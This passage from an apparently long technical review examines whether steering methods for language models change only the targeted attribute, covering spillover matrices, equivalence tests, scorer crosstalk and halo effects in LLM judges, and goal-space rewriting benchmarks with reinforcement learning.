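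For the intervention part, they steered one trait at a time with prompts built from 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative", and qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". Each of the five traits had nine levels, with 50 biographies at each level, for a total of 2,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered all 300 items of the longer questionnaire, which fills a complete five-by-five matrix of steered traits against measured traits.

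Efficacy was high. In 11 of 12 models, the average rank correlation between the level in the prompt and the measured score was at least 0.80. From the lowest level to the highest, Flan-PaLM 540B's median score rose by an average of 3.67 points out of a possible 4. The median score of Mistral 7B Instruct, the weakest model, rose by an average of 0.78 points.

The steering also looked specific, but the evidence for this is less exact. The paper plots the full matrix for the 62-billion-parameter model. In that model, median openness stayed near 3, the middle of the scale, when prompts targeted other traits. Extraversion and agreeableness were similarly stable. Conscientiousness and neuroticism fluctuated the most, though less than when they were the target. The main text gives no numbers for these fluctuations, so readers can't calculate a spillover ratio from it.

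The scores also come from questionnaire answers, which the researchers obtained by comparing the probabilities of the five possible ratings. For the social media posts, a separate tool rated personality from the text, and the average correlation between prompted and rated levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82 across four models. These correlations show that steering works on written text, but they cover only the trait each prompt targeted, so they don't show that the other traits stay unchanged.

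A further experiment set each of the five traits to extremely high or extremely low in the same prompt, covering all 32 combinations. This is harder because the traits can't always rise and fall together. In Flan-PaLM 8B, the median agreeableness score rose by 1.75 points between the lowest and highest settings when the prompt mentioned only agreeableness, but by 0.64 when it set all five traits. A good result from steering one attribute at a time therefore doesn't guarantee that a user can choose any combination.

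Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by checking that each same-trait correlation is the largest in its row and column, and Serapio-García and colleagues applied this check to the two questionnaires. The check is too lenient for interventions. The invented example above passes it, since 1.2, 1.0 and 1.5 are each the largest entry in their row and column, yet steering formality still has a spillover ratio of 0.58.

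### Showing that an attribute did not change

Treating non-significant off-target changes as zero is a common mistake. A non-significant result means the data are compatible with no change, but they may also be compatible with a large one, especially if the sample is small.

In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo write stories and steered it towards or away from social events, meaning events that change relationships or social structure. Another language model, which was not told how each story had been produced, marked the main events and labeled each as social, internal (a change within a character), world-state (a change in the outside world) or a combination. At a fairly low strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 5.85 percentage points. The share of internal events changed by −2.26 points, with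 a corrected p-value of 1.000 and a 95% interval from −6.87 to 2.51. Even with that p-value, the data were compatible with a spillover larger than the effect on the target, and the paper does not claim that the change was zero.

An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first chooses a margin, the largest change that would not matter in practice. The test then asks whether the data rule out every change outside it. With a margin of 0.2 standard deviations, one tests whether the effect is above −0.2 and whether it is below 0.2, each at the 5% level. The attribute passes if both tests succeed. In large samples, with an estimated effect d, a standard error SE and a margin m, this means

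(d + m) / SE > 1.645 and (m − d) / SE > 1.645

which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests leaves 5% on one side.

In the example, steering formality changes length by 0.1 standard deviations. If the 90% interval for this effect runs from 0.03 to 0.17, length passes. The change is real, because the interval excludes zero, but too small to matter by the chosen standard. If the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.35, the result is inconclusive. An ordinary significance test would find no significant change in this second case, so a careless reader would take it for the better result. To get an interval as narrow as the first, the second study would need about 13 times as many prompts, because the interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

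An interval that lies entirely beyond the margin, such as 0.55 to 0.85 for difficulty, shows spillover large enough to matter.

The result depends on the margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the data and keep it small relative to the expected efficacy. A margin of 0.2 is a sixth of the effect when steering moves formality by 1.2, but if steering moves formality by only 0.3, another attribute could pass with a spillover ratio above 0.6.

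The sample size should be the number of prompts, because outputs from the same prompt resemble one another. Treating ten outputs from one prompt as ten independent results makes the interval too narrow. Jung and colleagues used a single prompt, "Write a long story", with 100 random seeds, so their intervals describe how much stories vary for that prompt but don't cover how the effects might differ for another.

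### Testing many cells at once

A matrix with three attributes has six off-diagonal cells. If there is no spillover and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 26%. Ten attributes at five strengths give 450 off-diagonal cells, which would produce about 22 false alarms on average.

The Holm correction, a standard remedy, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Jung and colleagues applied it separately at each strength. At the strength in the example above, the 95% intervals for social events excluded zero in both directions, but the corrected p-values were just over 0.05, so they did not count these effects as significant.

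Corrections for multiple comparisons can also make a test impossible to pass. In a separate analysis of how well activations predict later events, Jung and colleagues ran 1,300 tests with 10,000 random resamples each. The smallest possible p-value was about 0.0001, while the Holm threshold for the first test was about 0.00004. No result could have been significant, however large the effect, and they explicitly declined to treat the lack of significance as evidence of no effect.

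A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes spillover harder to detect, which favours a researcher trying to show specificity. The researcher could test 50 extra attributes, correct for all of them, and report that nothing changed significantly. Equivalence tests avoid this problem. To claim that every off-target attribute stayed within the margin, the researcher needs every test to succeed, so no correction is necessary. If even one attribute truly changed by more than the margin, the researcher could make the false claim only if that attribute's own test erred, which happens at most 5% of the time. Testing more attributes also makes the claim harder to establish, as it should. A researcher who instead picks out the attributes that passed does need a correction.

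### Random directions and reversed signs

Steering along a random direction of equal norm (length), as Ong and colleagues did, shows whether any push of that size would change the text. Srivastav (2026) used this control in *Steering the Language Axis* to test a direction for switching a small Qwen model from English to Chinese. At one layer and strength, steering along the language direction produced text in which 99.4% of characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7% for random directions. Steering from Chinese to English cut the share of Chinese characters from 89.0% to 0.1%, while random pushes left it at 86.6%. In a small Llama model, however, random pushes at late layers also caused some drift between languages.

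Steering in a random direction can also change an attribute considerably. In the story experiment, a random direction lowered the share of social events by 6.58 points at a strength of 16 times the natural spread of activations along the social direction. Steering away from social events lowered their share by 24.36 points compared with no steering, but by 17.78 points compared with random steering. About a quarter of the apparent effect may therefore be a general disturbance. These figures cover only the target attribute. Testing spillover requires scoring the randomly steered outputs on every attribute, which adds another row to the matrix.

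Jung and colleagues used only one random direction, and they note that it is little evidence of how random directions behave in general. With 19 random directions, a real direction that was no different from them would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest effect, which is the usual 5% significance level.

Reversing the sign of the push is a separate control. If a direction represents an attribute, pushing along it should raise the attribute and pushing against it should lower it. One can split any effect into a part that reverses and a part that doesn't:

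reversing part = (effect of +α − effect of −α) / 2

shared part = (effect of +α + effect of −α) / 2

A pilot experiment on the model Gemma shows why this matters. At a strength of 16, steering away from social events lowered their share by 23.67 points, as intended, but steering towards them lowered it by the same amount. The part of the effect that reverses with the steering direction was zero, because every story steered in either direction was incoherent and contained no events. Steering in a random direction produced no incoherent stories, so a study that steered only away from social events and used a random direction for comparison would have reported a large success specific to the social-events direction.

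Steering through the logits allows similar controls. When An and colleagues shuffled their token scores among the tokens, which is like choosing a random direction, accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points for reading level and 25 to 36 for politeness. They also steered towards elementary texts with the scores for advanced ones, which is more like reversing the sign, and accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. Accuracy therefore depends on which token gets which score, and not just on the size of the change to the logits.

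Their check for vocabulary from other reading levels was a small matrix, and they made similar ones for politeness and toxicity. For each class, such as "elementary" or "polite", they took the 500 most typical tokens and measured their share of a text. Steering raised the share for the target class and lowered it for every other class, while prompting alone changed the shares very little.

This is weaker evidence of specificity than it appears. The method used the same scores to choose which tokens to favour and which to count, so it was almost certain to raise the target share. Adding words typical of one class also leaves less room for words typical of another. Scoring the more polite texts for reading level, for example, would have tested discriminant validity more directly.

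### A complete row from the story experiment

For OLMo, Jung and colleagues scored all three event types under both signs, using 2,400 stories in total. At the two highest strengths, the changes from unsteered stories were, in percentage points:

| Direction of steering | Strength | Social events | Internal events | World-state events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards social | 16 | +17.1 | −7.0 | −9.8 |
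| Towards social | 32 | +26.1 | −16.1 | −24.5 |
| Away from social | 16 | −24.4 | +11.6 | +2.1 |
| Away from social | 32 | −32.7 | +15.7 | +4.0 |

All of these changes were significant after correction except the two increases in world-state events. The figures are in percentage points, so the ratios below are not standardised, but all three columns use the same scale.

When steering towards social events, doubling the strength worsened the spillover ratio from −0.41 to −0.62 for internal events and from −0.57 to −0.94 for world-state events. At the higher strength, the model lost almost one point of world-state events for every point of social events it gained. When steering away from social events, doubling the strength left the ratio for internal events at −0.48. Reporting only one ratio at one strength would have hidden this difference.

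Internal events fell with steering one way and rose with steering the other, as one would expect if the social direction overlapped with a direction for internal events. World-state events fell sharply with steering towards social events but rose only slightly with steering away from them. At the higher strength, the part of this change that reversed with the sign of the steering was −14.2 points and the part shared by both signs was −10.2, so much of the change did not depend on the sign. Some of it was damage, since 7 of the 100 stories steered towards social events at this strength contained no events and scored zero on all three types. But seven stories can lower the average by at most 7 points, so they can't account for most of the 24.5-point fall.

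The labeling rules may also explain part of the spillover. An event could have several labels, so the three shares did not have to add up to 100%. But each event needed at least one, so an event that stopped being social had to be internal or world-state. If many events in the unsteered stories were purely social, steering away from social events would therefore raise the other shares.

The experiment steered only towards social events, so it fills one row of a three-row matrix. It can't show whether steering towards internal events would reduce social ones by a similar amount, or at all.

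## How errors in measurement create or hide spillover

Each score in the matrix of steered against measured attributes may reflect more than the attribute it is named for. If a formality scorer also rates longer texts as more formal, an intervention that changes only length will seem to change formality too. Researchers therefore need to validate the scorers in this respect before using them to test the discriminant validity of an intervention.

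### The crosstalk matrix

Let t be the list of true changes in the attributes and o the list of changes in their scores, all in standard deviations. If each change in score is a weighted sum of the true changes, then

o = C t

where C is the crosstalk matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rise in score i when attribute j rises by one standard deviation and nothing else changes. Perfect scorers would have ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

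Take a formality scorer that also responds to length with a weight of 0.4, and a length scorer that makes no errors:

observed formality = true formality + 0.4 × true length

observed length = true length

If a formality scorer adds 0.4 for each unit of added length, an intervention that lengthens a text by 1 without changing its formality appears to raise formality by 0.4. The same error hides spillover when an intervention lengthens the text by 1 and lowers its formality by 0.4, because the measured formality change is 0. This crosstalk also distorts measured efficacy. If steering towards formality truly adds 0.5 of formality and 1 of length, the measured changes are 0.9 and 1, and the spillover ratio for length appears to be 1.1 instead of 2.0.

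Random scoring errors average out as the number of prompts grows, but crosstalk, where the scorer for one attribute responds to changes in another, does not. Adding prompts therefore only narrows the confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Estimating the matrix and inverting it

To estimate the column for length, one takes pairs of texts that differ in length by a known amount and in nothing else, scores both texts on every attribute, and divides the average differences by the known one. Doing this for each attribute fills C, and the true changes are then

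t = C⁻¹ o

In the example, this means subtracting 0.4 times the observed change in length from the observed change in formality, which gives 0.4 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.

Pairs of texts that differ in only one attribute are hard to make. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a model to write pairs of scientific claims in which one version was meant to be longer without claiming more. The model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something new. In 67.4% of 46 such pairs, most of the human annotators thought the padding had changed the strength of the claim. Filtering out these phrases cut the figure to 10.9%. Without the human check, a correct response to a stronger claim would have looked like spillover from length.

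Recovering attribute changes by inversion becomes unstable when two scorers respond to nearly the same mixture of attributes. Suppose the formality and difficulty scores each respond to their own attribute with weight 1 and to the other with weight 0.9. If the formality score changes by 1.00 and the difficulty score by 0.90, inversion implies that only formality changed, by 1. If both scores change by 0.95, it implies that both attributes changed by 0.5. Errors of 0.05 in the scores can therefore make an intervention that changed only formality appear to have a spillover ratio of 1.

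For a yes-or-no attribute such as refusal, the correction is a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If a judge correctly labels a share q₁ of refusals and a share q₀ of all other outputs, and calls a share p of outputs refusals, the true share is

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this to language models used as judges, and estimates q₁ and q₀ from outputs that people have labelled. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a true rise in refusals from 20% to 40% is measured as a rise from 42% to 54%. Dividing the measured rise of 12 points by the denominator, 0.6, gives the true rise of 20 points.

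A correction magnifies errors when it has a small denominator or relies on few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the correction for one film catalogue relied on three labelled examples of one class, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

The error rates may also differ between the texts being compared. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), Mistral Large graded biology answers from two models. The denominator was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's, and correcting both with one set of error rates reversed the sign of the comparison. This is a reason to estimate the crosstalk separately on steered and unsteered text.

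### What formulas and classifiers confuse

The errors of a formula follow from its terms. The Flesch-Kincaid grade is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

so it confuses difficulty with punctuation and with long words that everyone knows. "The children were eating bananas yesterday afternoon" gets a grade of 12.4. "The set is not closed" gets −1.8, although it means little to someone who hasn't studied topology.

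Readability formulas have the advantage that anyone can audit them. If a grade rises, a reader can calculate how much came from longer sentences and how much from longer words, which no one can do with a judge's opinion. But this doesn't make the formula a measure of what readers mean by difficulty. An experimenter who uses only the formula has tested whether steering changes the Flesch-Kincaid grade without changing other scores, and should describe the result that way.

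A trained classifier can learn subtler cues, but it will use anything that predicts the labels in its training data. The sentiment classifier in Hu and Li's experiment had probably learned that restaurant reviews are positive. Labels from people don't prevent this. Chen and colleagues took five public sets of labels, mostly about which of two answers is better, and correctly predicted 55% to 67% of the labels from surface features alone. In one set, RewardBench, the preferred answer was never the longer one, a restriction meant to remove the influence of length. As a result, picking the shorter answer was correct for 59.7% of pairs, so a classifier trained on those labels could learn to reward brevity.

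### Halo effects in language-model judges

A language model used as a judge can score any attribute that someone can describe, and a description can capture what readers mean by an attribute better than a formula can. The characteristic weakness of such a judge is the halo effect, in which an overall impression or the score on one criterion shifts the other scores in the same direction. The term comes from research on human raters.

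In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate answers to 500 difficult user queries on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They instructed the models not to mix criteria, yet most pairs of criteria correlated above 0.93. That is suspicious because completeness and conciseness can conflict, but an answer can be good in several ways at once, so the correlations don't prove a halo effect.

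Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to separate the two explanations. Twelve language models scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli used a statistical model to remove the estimated effects of essay quality, judge severity and competency difficulty, then correlated what was left. The average correlation between competencies ranged from 0.15 for the least affected judge to 0.49 for the most affected.

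Human raters show halo too. On two sets of English essays that both the models and pairs of trained raters had scored, no model showed more halo than the human rater in the pair who showed more of it. Sunkavalli added this comparison after seeing the first results and considers the question unresolved.

Agreement with human scores doesn't rule out a halo effect either. In *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), GPT-4.1 rated the writing of second-language learners. Its complexity scores correlated with human complexity scores at 0.848, but its overall scores correlated with the same human scores at 0.927. Someone who saw only the first correlation would probably think the model measures complexity well.

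Deliberate edits give more direct evidence, because the experimenter knows what changed. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of edit to 1,000 texts and had GPT-3.5 score the results on 11 criteria. The scores form, in effect, a crosstalk matrix. Contradicting a fact in the source text lowered the score for non-contradiction by 3.68 points and the score for fluency by 2.80. Making sentences needlessly complex lowered simplicity by 0.58 and grammaticality by 0.56, although the edit was meant to leave grammar intact. With this judge, steering a text to be harder to read would seem to damage its grammar almost as much as its simplicity. GPT-4 was even worse at ignoring irrelevant changes. Both models are now old, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about current judges.

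Crosstalk varies by attribute as well as by judge. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a bias of less than 0.011 towards longer answers across its judges, though it used only one set of instructions for comparing pairs of answers. The weight of 0.4 in the worked example is therefore not typical of how judges respond to length.

Some scoring rules make the score for one attribute depend on another. The judge in *Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) marks every incoherent output as a steering failure. This is sensible for ranking methods by usefulness, but the target score alone can't show whether steering failed to change the style or changed it and made the text incoherent.

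### When one model both steers and scores

Scoring errors do more harm when the scorer also helped to choose the intervention. Suppose an experimenter steers along a unit vector and measures the attribute along the same vector at the same layer. In the earlier calculation for overlapping directions, this is the case where the cosine is 1, so steering with strength α raises the measurement by exactly α, even if the vector actually represents text length. Algebra guarantees this increase, so it isn't evidence that the attribute changed.

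Scoring the generated text instead removes the guarantee, but the problem remains. If the formality classifier with a weight of 0.4 on length guides the steering, lengthening a text by 2.5 standard deviations raises the classifier's score as much as increasing its real formality by one standard deviation. If lengthening the text is easier than making it more formal, steering will tend to produce longer texts, and scoring them with the same classifier will make the steering look successful.

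A judge can have this effect even when it isn't used to build the vector. In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried 50 combinations of layer and strength per concept in each search, and used a judge's scores both to guide the search and to report the best result. The highest of 50 noisy scores is biased upwards, and crosstalk in the judge can affect which combination is selected. These problems matter less for their main question, how many trials a search needs, than for a claim about specificity. They also ran a check with another judge. The remedy is to choose the layer and strength with one scorer, then report results from a different scorer on new prompts.

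*MetaSteer* (2026) notes that steering studies typically rely on a single judge, sometimes from the same model family that supplied the training or evaluation data. Judges also tend to favour their own writing, and *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reports that later work has linked this preference to how familiar the text is. Steering could therefore seem to lower quality when it has only made the text less familiar to the judge. *Genesis Steering* (2026) reduces this risk by using a judge from a different family than the steered models, and compares the judge's labels with those of two scorers that don't share its prompt.

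### Checking the scorers

Using two scorers per attribute helps only if they make different errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared ordinary LLM judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without generating text, on 5,003 judgments. Where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. Pairing a judge with a formula is probably better than pairing two judges, because an overall impression of the text can't affect a formula's score.

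Human ratings are most useful when the raters don't know which texts were steered or towards what. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes human ratings its main criterion because model judges may share biases. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed the judge's verdict, which makes people more likely to agree with it.

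A judge also has to be tested on distinctions as fine as those it will be used to measure. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, a judge agreed with a human annotator on 94% of steered outputs, but the only labels were normal, related to the target concept, and corrupted. This agreement supports using the judge to detect a concept, but not to measure a small shift in formality.

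Model judges should also be blind to the aim of the steering. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), telling an LLM that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed a business model shifted the LLM's ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. A prompt that mentions the aim of the steering could plausibly shift ratings too.

Scoring one attribute per call reduces halo effects but doesn't eliminate them. When Sunkavalli had six of the cheaper judges score each competency separately, the median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. Hu and colleagues found strong crosstalk even though they asked for each criterion separately, and telling the judge to consider only that criterion barely reduced it.

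Joint scoring also makes the verdict on one criterion depend on the other criteria being scored. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared Qwen3-32B's verdicts on medical conversations when it judged each criterion alone and when it judged them together. Individual verdicts matched 88.7% of the time. By a stricter measure, only 36% of conversations got the same verdict on every criterion. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance explains little of the difference.

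These checks mostly look for responses to the wrong attribute, but a scorer can also hide spillover by failing to respond to the right one. Edited pairs can test for both. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims to make them broader or more confident. They kept the edits that human annotators agreed had strengthened the claim, without telling the annotators which version was the original. Seven judges then assessed whether each claim went beyond its evidence. Their verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of edits that changed only format, register or word order, but changed for only 31.9% of edits that should have mattered, and for 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may". If steering removed the hedges from a text, these judges would usually record no change. A spillover score near zero is therefore weak evidence of specificity unless edited pairs have shown that the scorer responds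 to changes of the size in question.

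## Rewriting tests that separate wrong amounts from unwanted changes

Chang and colleagues avoided the problems of model judges by scoring texts with formulas. In their test, a model rewrites a text to change several attributes by particular amounts, for example to make it much harder to read and slightly shorter. They measure errors in the amount of the requested change separately from changes in directions that nobody requested. A matrix of steered against measured attributes can't separate these errors, because it has no target amount to compare the result with.

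### Goal space

A text's scores on several attributes can serve as the coordinates of a point. Chang and colleagues call the space of these points goal space and rescale each attribute so that most ordinary texts fall between 0 and 1. Every request involves three points: the source text z₀, the goal z\*, and the model's output ẑ. The requested change is z\* − z₀, and the actual change is ẑ − z₀.

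Steering error is the straight-line distance between the output and the goal:

steering error = ‖z\* − ẑ‖

The gap z\* − ẑ has a part parallel to the requested change and a part perpendicular to it. Dividing the length of each part by a different quantity gives the other two measures:

miscalibration = parallel part / ‖z\* − z₀‖

orthogonality = perpendicular part / ‖ẑ − z₀‖

Zero is the best score on all three, so high orthogonality is bad.

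Suppose a text scores 0.2 for both difficulty and formality, and a user wants to raise difficulty to 0.6 without changing formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.5 on both, so z₀ = (0.2, 0.2), z\* = (0.6, 0.2) and ẑ = (0.5, 0.5). The output misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.3 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.316. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Formality also rose by 0.3, so the total change is √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.424 and orthogonality is 0.3 / 0.424 = 0.71. In the original units, the user asked to raise the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 4.8 to 8.9 and got about 7.9, while the formality score rose from 46 to 55.

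Miscalibration is relative to what the user requested, and orthogonality is relative to what the model did. Orthogonality is therefore the sine of the angle between the requested and the actual change. When a request names one attribute and only one other attribute changes, the size of the spillover ratio is the tangent of the same angle. In the example the angle is 45°, so the ratio is 1 and the orthogonality 0.71. The three measures fit together as

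steering error² = (miscalibration × requested distance)² + (orthogonality × actual distance)²

Miscalibration and orthogonality can both fall without reducing the steering error, because when the model makes larger changes, a smaller proportion of unwanted change can still be a larger amount.

### The rewriting requests

The main test used four attributes:

| Attribute | Measure | Value at 0 | Value at 1 |
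|---|---|---|---|
| Reading difficulty | Flesch-Kincaid grade | 2.8 | 12.9 |
| Formality | Heylighen-Dewaele score | 40.4 | 69.1 |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD | 44.8 | 128.5 |
| Length | Word count | 78 | 1,509 |

The Heylighen-Dewaele score rises with the share of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, and falls with the share of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections. MTLD is roughly the average number of words in a text before repetition pushes the ratio of distinct words to total words below 0.72. The values at 0 and 1 are the ends of the range containing the middle 95% of 8,303 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and recaps of TV episodes.

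From these, Chang and colleagues drew 64 source texts, weighting the draw so that rare combinations of scores would be about as likely as common ones. They gave each text 32 goals, making 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three randomly chosen attributes by 0.1 to 0.7, up or down, and left the fourth as it was. They drew the goals uniformly, so "more formal but shorter" was as likely as "more formal and longer".

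The prompt used words instead of these numbers, with "slightly" for changes below 0.2, "much" for changes above 0.5, and no modifier in between. In the main comparison, it also included an instruction to change nothing else, even if the result sounded awkward. The models tested included GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, several sizes of Llama 3 and Qwen3, and smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

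### Larger models improved the amount more than the direction

GPT-4.1 had the lowest median steering error, 0.429, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.452. Choosing random levels for each attribute would give 0.770. Median miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version.

Orthogonality hardly improved. Llama 3.3 70B had the best median of any model, 0.718, which means slightly more movement off the requested line than along it. Moving in a random direction in four dimensions gives a median of about 0.91, so 0.718 is better than random but still far from zero.

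Not all of the measured orthogonality is spillover. Suppose a user asks for text that is much harder and slightly more formal, a change of (0.6, 0.1), and the model delivers (0.4, 0.3). The model changed only the attributes the user wanted changed, but the orthogonality is 0.46 because it changed them in the wrong proportions. Each request in the main test named three of the four attributes, so the 0.718 combines wrong proportions among those three with unwanted change in the fourth. Measuring spillover alone would require reporting the change in the fourth attribute separately.

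The clearest evidence that attributes interfere with one another is that models make larger errors when asked to move difficulty and formality in opposite directions. Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.535 on these requests, compared with 0.404 on requests to move both in the same direction, as they usually move in natural text. GPT-4.1 and the largest DeepSeek and Qwen models showed the same pattern. Vague wording can't easily explain the gap, because both groups of requests used the same words for amounts.

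Chang and colleagues also checked whether the model just carries over correlations from the source texts. They took 128 rewrites per request from Llama 3.1 8B and used a regression to remove the variation in attributes that the source and the instruction could explain. Many of the attributes were positively correlated in the sources, but many of these correlations became negative in the remaining variation. This suggests that the model adds some entanglement of its own, though the analysis covers one small model and doesn't show whether that entanglement came from its training data.

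### Prompting, resampling and retraining

Changing the prompt mainly helped the model change the requested attribute by the right amount. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing the instruction to change nothing else and adding concrete editing advice, such as combining short sentences, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Including that instruction lowered orthogonality somewhat, but orthogonality stayed high under every prompt. The instruction probably causes this trade-off by making the model more cautious about changing anything, including what the user asked for.

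Best-of-N sampling has the model write N versions and keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four versions, Llama 3.1 8B reached a median error of 0.404 and an orthogonality of 0.673, better than any model's single attempt. The model can therefore produce better rewrites than it usually does. But each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The method also requires a numerical goal, and a user who only asks for "slightly more formal" text hasn't given one.

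For reinforcement learning, Chang and colleagues simplified the task to difficulty and formality, with one to be changed and the other kept. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 rewrites for each training request. Training used the eight best and eight worst, and made rewrites with a low steering error more likely. They then tested the model on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts, with these average results:

| Model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
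|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on steering error beat picking the best of 128 attempts by getting the amount of change right. Orthogonality rose slightly after training, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 after training, but its results table lists that figure for best-of-128.) These values aren't comparable with the earlier 0.718, because this test has two attributes instead of four, changes one at a time, and reports means instead of medians.

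### Copying the source

The untrained model had low orthogonality partly because it changed so little. Of its 1,024 outputs, 135 (13.2%) copied the source, and each of these gets a perfect orthogonality score of 0. The formula divides zero by zero for a copy, so the evaluation has to set this score by convention. Copies get a miscalibration score of 1 because they make none of the requested change. The untrained model's average miscalibration was 0.986, close to what a program that copied every text would get.

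In the worked example, copying the source would give an orthogonality of 0, which is better than the actual output's 0.71. But copying would give a steering error of 0.4, which is worse than the output's 0.316, because the output did most of what the user wanted, even though it also became more formal.

After training on steering error, the model no longer copied its sources, and its rewrites shared much less wording with them. BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.864 to 0.529. The slight rise in orthogonality may be due to the absence of copies. If the untrained model's 135 copies count as zeros, its other 889 outputs averaged 0.169, a little worse than the trained model's 0.160. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of requests, but it suggests that training did not increase the proportion of unwanted change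 in texts that actually changed. A study that reports orthogonality should therefore also report the number of copies and the result without them.

### Why neither part works alone as a reward

Rewarding a model for reducing one part of the error does not train it to control the other. In the worked example, any output with a difficulty of 0.6 has zero miscalibration, whether its formality is 0.2 or 0.9. Formality can therefore drift when a model is trained on miscalibration alone, and in the experiment that model's orthogonality rose to 0.366.

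The model trained on orthogonality alone had an average miscalibration of 1.463. Copying every text unchanged would have given 1, so the model must sometimes have moved in the wrong direction or by more than twice the requested amount. Orthogonality doesn't penalize these errors. If the user asks for a harder text and the model makes it easier, the result still has an orthogonality of 0 as long as its formality is unchanged. Chang and colleagues also suspect that rewarding orthogonality alone leaves too many outputs tied, which leads to overfitting.

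The model trained on the full error learned some real editing techniques. In one example, the task was to make a Reddit post more formal and easier to read. The untrained model raised the formality score from 41.2 to 64.0, but it also raised the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 6.0 to 13.2, using phrases such as "nocturnal excursion". The trained model reached a formality of 53.7 at a grade of 5.8 by cutting the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5. This example had the largest improvement, so it shows what is possible but is weak evidence about the typical case.

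The trained model did less well in another example, when asked to make a news story much more informal. It filled the story with "like" and "totally". The formality score fell from 56.7 to 39.4, but the filler lengthened the sentences from 23 words to 33, and the grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6.

Results for requests that named both attributes are also less encouraging than they first appear. Before training, average orthogonality was 0.216 when the two changes followed the usual correlation and 0.330 when they went against it. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. Chang and colleagues take the vanished gap as a sign of more independent control, but it closed almost entirely because the easier requests got worse. (Copying may have kept both of the earlier figures low.)

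### Problems with the design

To check the formulas, Chang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to pick which of two versions was harder, more formal, more varied or longer. Its choices matched the formulas in 73% of pairs for difficulty and formality, 67% for lexical diversity and 84% for length. This is modest support, especially as a small model is an unreliable judge. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning also optimise the same formulas that are used to score the results. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026), which controls readability with a feedback loop, lists this as a limitation of its own results.

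Some goals may also be impossible. The sampling kept each attribute between 0 and 1, but nobody checked whether a text could have the whole combination and still tell the same story. Lengthening a text by 0.7 means adding about 1,000 words, which forces the writer to pad or invent. There is also a limit to how many pronouns a writer can remove from a first-person anecdote. The lowest achievable steering error is therefore unknown, and probably above zero. Skilled editors could help estimate it by attempting a sample of the requests.

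*What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley et al., 2025) solves this problem by taking goals from the model's own outputs. It splits a user's shortfall into a producibility gap, between the best possible output and the best the model can produce, and a steerability gap, between the best the model can produce and what the user gets from it. The producibility gap is zero because the model has already produced the goal. In the main study, people tried to recreate images, and raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory.

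One could score one of the model's rewrites and use those scores as the goal for a new attempt. This would guarantee that the goal is reachable. But if a model nearly always makes texts more formal when it makes them harder, its rewrites will rarely supply a goal that is harder and less formal, and the test would leave out the requests that best reveal spillover. It would be better to also use goals that don't come from the model's rewrites.

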